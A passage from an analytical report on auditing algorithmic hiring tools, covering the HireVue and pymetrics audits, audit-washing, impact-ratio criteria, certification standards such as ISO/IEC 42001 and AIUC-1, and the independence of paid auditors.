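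ORCAA examined one use of the software, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, according to its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020). Applicants answered interview questions on a webcam and played psychometric games. Algorithms then scored them in eight areas, such as communication and adaptability. The employer invited the highest-ranked applicants to an interview, rejected the lowest-ranked, and had a person review the rest.

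ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a customer, an AI fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It entered their concerns in an Ethical Matrix and helped HireVue draw up a list of tasks. ORCAA's headline finding was that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

It also reported that the software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little for the algorithm to work with, and that the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap. It was still studying whether accents affected scores, and had found signs that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment halfway.

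ORCAA acknowledged that it had not comprehensively audited HireVue's algorithms. It left out the custom assessments that HireVue built to predict outcomes such as an applicant's future sales. It described the use it examined as "not necessarily common or representative" of the business, and explained that it had encouraged HireVue to choose a challenging one. It considered the accuracy of the scores only where accuracy was relevant to fairness, and it relied on HireVue's word about data security and which fixes were complete.

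HireVue announced the result in a press release on 12 January 2021. It quoted the headline finding but inserted its own name, in brackets, before "assessments" (HireVue, 2021). ORCAA had been referring to the assessments it examined, but the altered quotation could easily suggest all of HireVue's products. In the next sentence, HireVue explained that ORCAA had audited an assessment for early-career candidates, but called this "a representative use case", which ORCAA had specifically declined to do. Readers had to accept a legal agreement before they could download ORCAA's report and compare the two documents.

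In *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, Engler (2021) accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's audit. Engler had read the report and did not think it supported the conclusion that all of HireVue's assessments were unbiased, because ORCAA had not examined the products that had drawn criticism, which analysed faces or predicted job performance. That slightly overstates the omission, since stakeholders did raise facial analysis with ORCAA, which recorded that HireVue was removing it from older models as they came up for annual review. But ORCAA did not test how facial analysis had affected anyone's score. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup that HireVue was undermining the legitimacy of the whole field by turning ORCAA's thoughtful analysis into marketing.

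HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied to VentureBeat that the company had mischaracterised anything. HireVue told The Markup that it had published the report and that its press release had specified the scenario. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said the scenario was representative because it overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. O'Neil declined to comment. ORCAA's chief strategist, Jacob Appel, told VentureBeat that people who disliked how HireVue had released the results should connect this with the lack of legal requirements. He wanted the law to make companies disclose audit reports as listed companies disclose their accounts.

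It is unclear who kept the scope narrow. According to Engler, ORCAA's report shows that ORCAA had proposed broader examinations. Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue was open to any type of audit, and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case to keep the discussions concrete. The published report supports neither account, because ORCAA wrote only that it had encouraged a challenging choice of use case.

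Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, was kinder to HireVue, calling it a pioneer whose example other businesses should follow, while allowing that damage control might have been part of its motive. The company did learn from the audit about short answers and abandoned assessments, and a firm that expects only ridicule for publishing an audit will probably keep the next one private.

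### Audit-washing

In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu cite HireVue as an example of the risk of *audit-washing*. The term, modelled on "greenwashing", means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look safer or fairer than the auditors showed it to be. They argue that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harms it was supposed to reduce.

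Goodman and Trehu propose four questions about any audit:

- **Who** is conducting it, and with what qualifications, independence and access to data?
- **What** are they examining, and at what point in the system's life?
- **Why** are they doing it? They might be checking compliance with a law, an ethical standard or the company's own claims.
- **How** are they doing it, and by what standards?

ORCAA, a consultancy working for HireVue, examined one use of the company's software, mostly through documents and conversations. Using its own method, ORCAA checked HireVue's procedures against US hiring guidelines and also gave advice. Anyone who read only the press release would have learned who did the audit and part of what they examined, but almost nothing about how it was done.

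ORCAA described its audit as "an extended conversation", and the work ended in task lists for the client, so it was closer to an assessment than an audit. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity said much the same in HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022), calling such reports "a consulting gig". It seems to have been an honest and somewhat useful assessment. The washing happened mostly in the announcement, so ORCAA could not have prevented it by doing better work, but it might have prevented it by insisting on approving the wording.

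### What each kind of access can reveal

An outsider who can only use the hiring program can still submit résumés that differ in one detail and compare their rankings. This testing often needs no help from the vendor, which makes it useful to journalists and academics. It can carry legal risks under US computer-access law, although Goodman and Trehu report that a federal judge ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under that law. But the outsider cannot see which real applicants the program has marked down, or why, and will miss any fault that appears only with résumés they did not submit.

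Auditors who have the code and data can check how the vendor builds and tests its models. Christo Wilson's team at Northeastern University had such access in 2020, when it audited pymetrics, a company whose hiring software scores applicants on games. Pymetrics said it checked each model against the four-fifths rule and retrained any model that failed. According to *Algorithm Audits*, the team examined whether the source code did this and whether someone could get around the check with malicious inputs. Engler adds that the team studied seven models, some of them chosen at random from recent clients, and did not tell pymetrics beforehand what the examination would involve. Reading the code also gave the team evidence about models that pymetrics had not yet built, which tests of finished models could not have provided.

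Pymetrics passed, but the audit was narrow. Wilson told HR Brew that the team had not tested whether the games identified people who would be good at the job, because that required a cognitive scientist. The team also did not publish bias figures for the finished models, according to Engler. Auditors also cannot learn from code how recruiters use the scores.

Documents and interviews can reveal problems that the code does not show. ORCAA, for example, heard about applicants who did not understand what the software was looking for. But an auditor who uses this method depends on what people say and write down. Zuloaga told HR Brew that HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access and that its scientists had supplied every analysis ORCAA requested. If so, ORCAA's method limited the audit more than HireVue's secrecy did. But when the client does the calculations, an auditor without the raw data cannot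 easily notice a mistake or a missing group.

Reading more documents does not remove this problem. HireVue also commissioned an organisational psychologist, Richard Landers, to review whether its tests were valid. HireVue reports that its staff spent 18 hours in meetings with Landers, who read nearly 1,000 pages and found no critical weakness. All of this material came from the company under review.

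Engler thinks auditors need unrestricted access to some combination of data, code and trained models. The source code and a representative sample of the data would often be enough, since auditors could use them to retrain the models, but examining the models in use is more thorough. Vendors would have to keep old versions so auditors could return to them. Engler also advises auditors not to assume good faith, and to check whether the company has manipulated what it hands over.

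### Secrets, departments and suppliers

Companies often refuse access by saying that their code and data are trade secrets. Rumman Chowdhury, then running the auditing company Parity, told VentureBeat that it would be unfair to make companies, particularly start-ups, share all their data and models. But a company can show its code to an auditor without publishing it. Northeastern's researchers signed a nondisclosure agreement covering pymetrics' code and data and, according to Engler, kept the right to report publicly on the audit. Agreements that also cover the findings do more damage. The Markup reported that almost all audit reports are covered by such agreements, which prevents auditing firms from comparing one another's work.

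A client's own departments can also obstruct an assessment. Hasan and colleagues found that when departments work in isolation or will not help, the assessment may be incomplete and omit serious risks. For example, the vendor's sales team may be the only people who know that some customers reject everyone below a certain score, and may see no benefit in telling an assessor. Hasan and colleagues ask clients for a responsive project manager and access to senior executives who can make other people cooperate.

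In other cases the client never had the information, so auditors can have full access to everything it owns and still be unable to examine the most important part. HireVue could not routinely test for bias by religion or disability, because employers often do not collect this information from applicants. Mökander and Floridi studied an ethics audit at the drug company AstraZeneca, where outside partners had supplied some of the training data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could check.

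### Audits of whole systems

In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for audits that examine how the parts of a system work together, as well as the model itself. They took their standard from aviation. After two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators found that Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review and that pilots lacked the training to deal with its errors. A test of one component could have missed both problems.

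Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents, including duplicates, and kept 58. They compared these with three conditions that aviation audits satisfy:

1. The auditors are independent and come from outside the organisation.
2. They follow a systematic, traceable process based on a standard or certification scheme.
3. They test at the level where the fault could occur, so they look for system faults by testing the system.

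All 58 papers met the third condition because Davis and colleagues had selected them for it. Most did not have an independent, external auditor, and over half did not specify an auditor's role at all. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification, so at most two papers could have met all three conditions.

This is weaker evidence about commercial auditors than it might seem. About two-thirds of the papers proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one, so they had no auditor who could be independent. Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases, in November 2024, and excluded standards published by the main international bodies. They acknowledge that they may have missed work in industry. Still, the review is good evidence that researchers had no shared method for auditing whole systems. The papers used more than 28 approaches to assess 33 qualities,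 and some reported a model's accuracy as if it were the performance of the whole system.

Access seems to be part of the reason. Davis and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the papers relied on internal auditing, and only about a quarter discussed the involvement of outside suppliers. They reject trade secrecy as an excuse, because auditors of medical devices and company IT systems get full access even though those industries also have secrets to protect.

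### Models without a single use

Suppose the vendor stops training its own models and instead sends each résumé to another company's general-purpose language model, with instructions to rate the applicant. That company could try to audit its model, but the model also drafts emails, answers medical questions and serves thousands of other purposes, so the assessors would have no manageable list of stakeholders and no obvious way to decide which errors matter most.

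The vendor has the opposite problem. It knows the purpose and can test how the model rates résumés, but it cannot inspect the training data, and the developer may change the model after the test. A bias test also would not reveal the risk of losing access to the model. Davis and colleagues mention that Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts.

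Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar propose separate audits of the model, of each application, and of how the developer governs the model and access to it. This gives each auditor a manageable task, but someone still has to connect the results. Only 29% of the papers that Davis and colleagues reviewed covered general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems, and developers rarely worked with the firms using their models to trace a risk from one to the other.

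### Narrow or broad?

The case for narrow audits is mostly practical. Calculating impact ratios is cheap, an auditor can repeat the calculation every year, and two auditors with the same data should get the same number. New York City requires narrow audits of this kind for hiring software. MacCarthy, interviewed by HR Brew, thought it would be a mistake to wait a decade or two for a better idea of what a good audit is when companies could already use the four-fifths rule.

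But a system can pass such a test and still be useless. An employer who chose applicants at random would select men and women at about the same rate and satisfy the four-fifths rule without considering ability. Software that judged applicants by their faces could also pass if it was equally inaccurate for everyone. Mona Sloane, a researcher at New York University, told Tech Monitor that audits can legitimise harmful technologies by distracting people from the assumptions behind them. Goodman and Trehu add that businesses may do no more than a measurable standard requires, because they have little reason to.

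In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported on a broader audit of nine government algorithms, which covered their management, data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. At least two auditors examined each agency through documents, interviews and observation. Only three of the algorithms met the requirements. The problems that Goodman and Trehu list include insecure IT practices and reliance on outside suppliers, neither of which would appear in an impact ratio. However, private companies might give auditors less access than these public bodies gave a public auditor. Broad audits also take more of everyone's time, which is a particular burden for small firms, and they depend more on judgement, which makes their results harder to compare.

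An audit can be narrow in different ways. ORCAA asked broad questions about one HireVue product but did little independent testing, while Northeastern's team asked pymetrics a narrow question and tested the answer thoroughly. It would be sensible to assess a system broadly when it is new or its use changes, and to run narrow tests at regular intervals in between. The broad assessment would help auditors choose the tests, as in Hasan and colleagues' procedure, and the tests would catch changes in the model.

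An audit report should state which product and version the auditors examined, when they examined it, and who was using it. It should list the uses, groups and harms the auditors left out, and identify who decided to leave them out. It should separate the figures the auditors calculated from those they accepted from the client, and list any access they requested but did not get. ORCAA disclosed much of this, but not who had limited the audit to one use.

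Clients can still overstate the result of a careful report. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), on a hiring product from Harver, describes the system and lists the company's and the auditor's responsibilities in separate sections. Yet in the introduction published with it, Harver writes that the findings indicate compliance, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". A bias audit under New York's law cannot ensure that. Auditors could make it harder for clients to overstate results by naming the product and the audit's main limits in the same sentence as the conclusion, so that a client would have to cut part of the sentence to hide them.

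## Against what standard is an algorithm judged?

Harver's claim that its tools are "fair and unbiased" would be hard to audit even if Harver gave an auditor full access. An auditor can check whether someone calculated an impact ratio correctly, but cannot check whether a hiring program is fair until someone states what evidence would count as fairness. Claims of transparency have the same problem. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, point out that the EU's AI Act relies on explainability but gives no specific rules or techniques for achieving it, so companies and auditors can interpret it differently. One auditor might accept a paragraph on the vendor's website, while another might want a reason for every rejected applicant.

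*Criteria* are the stated requirements used to judge a system. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, say that an auditor must be able to verify or observe each criterion, and that it must be precise enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion. All six authors work for BABL AI, and four also wrote Hasan and colleagues' paper. They published the full criteria they devised for New York City's law on hiring software, so readers can trace one principle through to the evidence.

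### From a principle to a record of evidence

Suppose the principle is that the résumé-ranking program must not discriminate by race or sex. Someone has to decide how to measure discrimination. The program might select one group less often than another or make more mistakes about one group, and these two measures can give conflicting results. In the earlier worked example, the program wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants in group A and 20% in group B, so it accepted 90% and 80% of them. If only qualified people had applied, the impact ratio would be 0.80 ÷ 0.90 = 0.89. That satisfies the four-fifths rule, even though the program rejected qualified applicants from group B twice as often as those from group A.

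New York City's law uses selection rates, which are easier to calculate because nobody has to establish who was qualified. But choosing them is a value judgement about which kind of unfairness matters, and the city made that judgement before any audits began.

The choice of groups is also a value judgement. The law requires figures for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, so an auditor can complete the audit without looking at age or disability. Lam and colleagues let a vendor leave out a group that is less than 2% of the sample, provided it gives a reason and reports the group's size and selection rate. Ratios for such small groups are unreliable, but applicants in those groups may still fare worst under the program.

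The principle can now become a criterion: the vendor shall disclose an impact ratio for every group that is selected at a lower rate than the most-selected group. Testing this requires a definition of "selected". If the program only gives scores, Lam and colleagues use the share of each group that scores above the median as its selection rate. In the earlier example of two employers who use the same ranking, this method gives a ratio of 0.92 and does not reveal the ratio of 0.54 at the employer who interviews only the top tenth.

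Lam and colleagues require a vendor that reports selection rates to justify its cut-off and disclose any customer-adjustable settings that affect who is selected. These requirements apply only to selection rates, so a vendor that reports scores against the median could apparently avoid them.

The threshold of 0.8 is a convention, and regulators could have chosen 0.7 or 0.9. Someone also has to decide what happens to a program that falls below it. Under Lam and colleagues' criteria, such a program does not automatically fail, but the vendor must explain why the group is at a disadvantage. The law is more lenient. An employer complies if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is public, whatever those results are.

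Lam and colleagues also require a test of statistical significance, which can give a different result from the threshold. Suppose an employer interviews 20 out of 100 men and 15 out of 100 women. The ratio is 0.75, below the threshold, but by the test they prescribe for samples of this size, a gap at least that large would appear about 35% of the time if the employer treated men and women alike. If the employer instead selected 52% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, the ratio would be 0.92, well above the threshold, but chance would almost never produce such a gap. It is again a value judgement whether to worry more about a large gap that may be due to chance or a small one that is almost certainly real.

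Finally, the vendor has to supply evidence. In outline, its file would contain:

- a definition of the tool, including which automated parts the analysis covers
- the dataset, its dates, and the reason it is suitable
- the way the vendor found out applicants' race and sex
- the meaning of "selected", and why that meaning is appropriate
- the ratio for each group, with a margin of error
- an explanation for every ratio below 0.8

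Another auditor with this file and the underlying data could repeat the arithmetic and should get the same numbers. But two auditors could disagree about whether the explanation for a low ratio is good enough. The vendor might say that fewer women had the required experience, and an auditor would have to decide whether the job really requires it. Lam and colleagues expect auditors to make such judgements, and think some auditors will need expertise in ethics or sociology. Because the principle has been turned into a criterion, much of the argument about fairness is now about particular entries in a file, which other people can see and object to.

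### Copying the accountants

Lam and colleagues call their method a *criterion audit* and model it on financial auditing. A company's managers prepare its accounts and an auditor checks them. Similarly, the vendor tests its own program and the auditor checks the vendor's evidence. The work has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn what the system does and how people use it.
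2. **Submission.** The vendor sends documents for each criterion. The auditor forms a provisional opinion, and may ask for more documents or interviews.
3. **Verification.** The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by reading message logs or watching the vendor repeat a calculation.
4. **Publication.** The auditor publishes a report that gives the result for each criterion, the overall result and a formal opinion. The vendor may see it first to correct errors of fact.
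5. **Certification.** The system receives a certificate showing whether it passed.

The criteria for New York go beyond what the law requires. Eight concern the impact ratios, three concern who at the vendor is responsible for the risk of bias, and three concern the vendor's own risk assessment. Lam and colleagues added the last six because they think an auditor cannot trust the ratios without knowing who made the choices behind them and why. In their example, an auditor learns from the risk assessment that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results. The auditor should tell the colleague checking the ratios, who can then ask whether "selected" should mean "on the first page".

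When the vendor runs the tests, the audit has the same problem as the HireVue audit, in which the client's scientists supplied the analyses. Lam and colleagues argue that this arrangement can make auditors more independent, because auditors who run the tests themselves end up judging their own work. They accept that having auditors run the tests may protect better against rubber-stamping. An auditor who watches the vendor repeat a calculation can confirm the arithmetic, but not that the vendor included every applicant. It would be safer for auditors to draw their own sample of the data and recalculate at least some of the ratios.

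The comparison with accounting fails in other ways, as Lam and colleagues admit. Financial auditors choose from four defined opinions, and investors know what each one means. An auditor who issues a "disclaimer of opinion", for instance, must explain why they are giving no opinion. Algorithm auditors have no widely adopted equivalent, so a reader may not know how far to trust a "pass". They also learn to handle borderline cases mostly on the job. Experts still disagree about how to define fairness mathematically, so whoever writes the criteria has to choose one definition over others.

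Accountants also work from rules that other people wrote, whereas BABL AI had to write its own criteria and then audited clients against them. Lam and colleagues warn that the criteria may not fit hiring systems they had not imagined. They also warn that companies could study the published criteria to game the audit, though they think this is no immediate concern. They do not report testing whether two auditors given the same file would reach the same opinion. That experiment would be fairly cheap and a good way to check whether the criteria are as unambiguous as intended.

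### What a management certificate covers

A vendor that wants a certificate from a better-known body can turn to ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an *AI management system*, the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to govern its work with AI. According to ISO (2023), any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply the standard, which offers a way to manage risk across the organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

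Suppose the vendor applies for certification. It has an AI policy, a committee that meets monthly, and a list of risks that includes sex discrimination. Its written procedure is to test each new model by comparing how many men and women score above the median. The certifier finds that staff follow the procedure, that the latest ratio was 0.92, and that the committee discussed it. The vendor gets its certificate, even though the employer who interviews only the top tenth is interviewing men at nearly twice the rate of women.

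The vendor has not broken its own rules, because it has none about customers' cut-offs. The certificate may also be accurate, since the vendor does manage its AI in an orderly way. A demanding certifier might have asked why the list of risks left out how employers use the scores, but the ratio of 0.54 would not by itself disqualify the vendor.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a *process standard*, which sets requirements for what an organisation does. An *outcome standard* sets requirements for how the system affects people, such as a minimum impact ratio. Process standards have an advantage when software changes often, because a good procedure also covers the vendor's next model. They can also catch harms that nobody yet knows how to measure. But a process standard protects applicants only if the process leads someone to look for the right problem and fix it, so a buyer who sees the certificate should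 still ask for the impact ratios.

ISO sells the standard in a package with ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, which gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on people. Its approach is closer to Hasan and colleagues' ethical risk assessment, because assessors examine a particular system. It could lead the vendor to ask employers about their cut-offs, but it does not set a level of harm that the system must stay below.

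The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance on managing risk. Cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the NIST framework has no direct certification path. A vendor's claim that it "follows NIST" may be true, but it does not mean that anyone outside the company has checked.

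### AIUC-1 and the accountants' offer

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched its own standard, AIUC-1, in 2025. *Agents* are AI programs that take actions, such as issuing a refund, as well as answering questions. The standard has more than 50 controls, including ones for security, safety and privacy. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, AIUC accredits outside auditors to check the controls, but runs the technical tests and issues the certificate itself.

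The tests involve thousands of hostile scenarios drawn from real incidents, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that a certificate lasts 12 months and that the company must have the agent tested at least every three months to keep it. This is a sensible answer to audits going out of date. But Zeltser adds that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should ask for the latest quarterly results.

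The accounting firm KPMG obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2025 and later an AIUC-1 certificate for an agent that interviews its staff to record their expertise. KPMG told CFO Dive that the agent went through more than 900 technical tests, which found no critical or major vulnerabilities. Aisha Tahirkheli, the KPMG principal who oversees responsible AI in its US operations, called the certificate "evidence of rigor" but said it did not eliminate risk.

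AIUC-1 works best where people already agree on the right answer. One of AIUC's examples is the risk that an agent pays a refund without authority. The company must limit which payment tools the agent can use and how much it can spend, and log its actions. Testers then try to make the agent exceed those limits, and they can tell whether it did without a theory of justice.

Bias is harder to fit into this pattern. LatticeFlow AI's published version of the controls requires safeguards against "biased outputs", which it lists alongside angry responses and offensive content. A tester can recognise a sexist remark in a single reply, but would have to compare scores across large groups of applicants to discover that a résumé-ranking agent puts 130 men and only 70 women in the top tenth. Without that comparison, the agent could probably pass. Zeltser also reports that documents alone can satisfy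 some of the controls that depend on judgement, and that the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers.

In October 2026 AIUC joined the AICPA, the professional body for US certified public accountants, to offer an assurance certification. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant assesses an organisation's controls over its information systems. The SOC 2 part of the certification may soon change, because the AICPA is consulting on changes to the criteria, as Umesh (2026) reported the same month in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*.

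Having both SOC 2 and AIUC-1 is useful to a company buying an agent, because SOC 2 covers the supplier's general controls and AIUC-1 covers risks specific to agents. But "business risk" is a different starting point from an ethical risk assessment's. A fault that loses the vendor a customer is clearly a business risk, while one that denies 30 women an interview may not be, at least until someone discovers it.

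Here is how each standard would deal with the employer who interviews only the top tenth:

| | What someone examines | What the vendor gets | Would it reveal the ratio of 0.54? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The vendor's policies and processes | A certificate | Only if the vendor's process covers customers' cut-offs |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | One system's possible effects on people | Guidance | Only if the assessors ask how employers use the ranking |
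| NIST framework | The vendor's management of AI risk | Guidance | Only if the vendor decides to look |
| AIUC-1 | One agent's controls, and its behaviour in tests | A 12-month certificate | Only if the testers compare groups of applicants |
| SOC 2 | Controls over information systems | An accountant's report | Very unlikely |
| Lam and colleagues' criteria | Impact ratios, responsibility and risk assessment | A published pass or fail | Yes, if the vendor reports that employer's selection rates |

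AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificates do not show that a bank has set up and controlled a particular use of AI properly. It also said that "certification" and "assurance" should not be treated as synonyms, using "assurance" to mean a check on one system where it is in use. AIUC disclosed a commercial interest in outside assurance when it said this, which makes the warning more credible.

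### Do standards improve the work or shrink it?

People who want more standards point to the disorder in auditing today. Lam and colleagues say auditors must decide for themselves how to audit, so quality varies and a law may fail to achieve its aim. With published criteria, outsiders can at least see what a "pass" required and compare one audit with another. AICPA (2025) similarly draws on the history of accounting to argue that reputable assurance depends on professional standards, which accredited bodies develop in the open and revise after public comment. The AICPA's members would get much of the resulting work, but the argument does not depend on who does it.

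The opposing worry is that auditors will check only what is easy to check. Verma and colleagues quote Michael Power's description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". A vendor may start a committee because the auditor will ask for minutes, and the minutes then count as evidence that the vendor takes bias seriously. Lam and colleagues see this danger in New York, which has detailed rules on disclosing impact ratios but does not require anyone to reduce a bias they reveal. They think very restrictive legal requirements can turn an audit into a checklist, while very broad ones are too easy to satisfy.

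Neither side has much evidence. None of these sources compares what happened to applicants under audits with and without a common standard, which is the comparison needed to settle the question. Still, the two positions are more compatible than they sound. A vendor may aim for 0.81 if it is judged only on a figure, or just write a good policy if it is judged only on that. Lam and colleagues ask for the figure together with the reasons behind it, which is harder to satisfy mechanically. But the result then depends more on the auditor, and a vendor that dislikes the extra questions can look for an auditor who does not ask them.

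### One standard for everything, or one for each sector?

A common standard lets a company that sells software to banks, hospitals and employers show one certificate to all of them, and it lets the buyers compare suppliers. It works reasonably well for processes, since every organisation needs someone who is responsible for AI risk and can change the product.

A single standard for all sectors works badly for outcomes. The 0.8 threshold comes from US guidelines on employee selection, and it would make little sense for software that detects cancer. A hospital needs to know how often the software misses the disease in each group of patients, and equal rates of diagnosis could be a bad sign if one group has more cancer. Even a standard for one sector may be too broad, since Lam and colleagues have doubts about whether their criteria fit every hiring system.

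AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board against using universal numerical thresholds to decide which uses of AI matter most. It preferred common factors, such as whether people can reverse the system's actions and how much sensitive data it can reach. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". For example, if every vendor of résumé-ranking software used the same test of median scores, they could all miss the same problem with employers' cut-offs.

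The best arrangement is probably common rules about evidence, with separate criteria for each use. Assurance work outside finance already has a similar arrangement under the international standard ISAE 3000, which Lam and colleagues cite. The standard leaves the choice of criteria open, but they should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The four-fifths rule is reliable and easy to understand, but it is incomplete as a test of discrimination because it doesn't account for who was qualified.

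## Can an auditor be independent of the client who pays?

If a client chooses and pays its auditor and will decide whom to hire next year, the auditor has a reason to pass a product that should fail. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and accountants accept this as long as there are safeguards. Lam and colleagues take the same position on algorithms. They count auditors as independent if they have no contract with the client, or if the client pays them under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. People who audit for a living can hardly avoid contracts, so their independence depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

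### Where the pressure comes from

The most obvious problem is dependence on fees. Engler argues in the Brookings paper that auditing firms may care about their reputation and standards, but only those that can sell their services will survive. Even if no client asks for a false report, a firm with five clients knows what losing one would cost, and may give a client the benefit of the doubt on a borderline finding without quite noticing.

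Auditors who also give advice have a further conflict of interest, because they may later have to judge that advice. Suppose a firm tells the vendor of the résumé-ranking program that removing hobbies will stop the model from relying on social class. If the vendor hires the firm to audit the model a year later, the firm cannot report that the problem remains without admitting that its advice failed.

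Even the hope of selling advice later can affect an audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits in finance, environmental protection and other fields. It cites Causholli and colleagues, who found that financial auditors tended to do worse audits when clients seemed willing to buy other services from them in future. Private garages that tested car emissions were also more likely to wrongly pass a car when they could sell its owner something else. But other researchers found that such opportunities had no effect on the quality of expert reports for takeover targets.

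A client can also influence the result without influencing the auditor's judgement, by controlling what the auditor examines and what the public hears. HireVue's press release showed the risk of letting the client control publication. On access, Raji and colleagues cite a study of factory monitoring by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose auditors missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. They conclude that an audit may work no differently from one the client did itself if the client picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has to do little about the findings.

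### Why strict auditors lose business

*Opinion shopping* means choosing the auditor most likely to give a favourable result. Lam and colleagues argue that almost nothing prevents it in AI auditing, and that a law can make it worse by setting only a minimum standard of independence.

Suppose the vendor needs an audit to comply with New York City's law on hiring software. One firm charges $50,000, draws its own sample of the data, questions the vendor's definition of "selected", and gives one client in five a bad report. Another charges $15,000, checks the vendor's arithmetic, and passes everyone. (These figures are invented.) If both audits meet the law's minimum requirements, the vendor can comply by hiring either firm. Vendors with something to hide will choose the cheaper firm, and so will most others, because the stricter audit costs $35,000 more, takes longer, and might produce a bad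 report. The stricter firm must then relax its methods or find clients who want more than compliance.

Any independence rule a firm adopts beyond the minimum therefore becomes what Lam and colleagues call a business risk. If the law did not require audits, the strict firm would instead face a shortage of clients. The Markup reported in 2021 that few companies hired auditors, because they had no obligation to and did not want the scrutiny.

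Financial auditors also face some pressure to be strict with their clients. Engler notes that Ernst & Young's reputation suffered after it missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at its client Wirecard. Investors lose money when an auditor is careless, so they have a reason to care who the auditor is, and they can sometimes sue. But a job applicant rejected by an algorithm rarely learns how it treated other applicants, and a company will not go bankrupt just because its algorithm discriminates. Engler adds that an auditor who clears a discriminatory algorithm shares no liability unless a contract says so.

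Lam and colleagues do not say how many clients have left strict auditors for lenient ones. Their employer, BABL AI, could benefit from rules that exclude cheaper competitors, an interest they disclose. Their argument is still convincing because it requires only that clients prefer to pay less for a report that satisfies the law. Researchers have also measured the effects of such a market in another field, as described below.

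### What a small firm can do

Hasan and colleagues cannot change who pays them, so they restrict what they and the client can do during an assessment. They fix the scope after the risk assessment and the test data before testing starts. They would prefer to have one group choose the data and another run the tests, but their team is too small, so they discuss, approve and freeze the dataset. They may change it later only by repeating and documenting the discussion.

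In the earlier example, the program wrongly rejected 20 of 100 qualified applicants in group B, a rate of 20%, against 10% in group A. Suppose the testers then look again at the 20 rejected résumés and decide that 10 are too incomplete to count. The rate falls to 10 out of 90, or 11%, and the gap between the groups almost disappears. If there were only 20 qualified applicants from group B, 4 of them wrongly rejected, removing just two would give the same 11%. The testers might sincerely believe that the résumés they removed were incomplete, but they would not have checked the accepted résumés for the same problem. Freezing the data prevents them from removing résumés selectively in this way.

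Fixing the scope also prevents a vendor from switching tests after seeing the results. Otherwise, a vendor that disliked the result above might ask the assessors to report selection rates instead, and the same data could then satisfy the four-fifths rule.

These rules cannot help if the team froze bad choices. The vendor might, for example, have supplied résumés only from its least demanding customer. The client also has a say in what the assessors publish, so it can keep an embarrassing result private. The rules do not affect the fee, and outsiders cannot check whether the team followed them. Hasan and colleagues accept that even a published assessment gives less assurance of independence than a third-party audit. Since BABL AI sells such assessments, they have an interest in showing that a small paid team can be trusted.

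A firm could make the rules more credible with little effort by giving a dated copy of its test plan to an outsider and publishing it with the results. It could also write protections into its contract. Engler recommends that clients pay before they see the results, and that auditors control publication, with narrow exceptions agreed in advance. Auditors should also keep their methods secret from the client and have no other financial relationship with it. These terms closely resemble those Northeastern University researchers had negotiated with pymetrics.

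### The pymetrics audit

Pymetrics wanted outside researchers to confirm that its hiring software met the four-fifths rule. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, explains how the researchers tried to stay independent of the company paying them. They considered working for free, but thought this would set a precedent that only people with other income could follow, and would exploit the graduate students who did some of the work. They decided to accept payment as a grant to the university, which added some institutional oversight, and to receive all of it before they delivered their findings.

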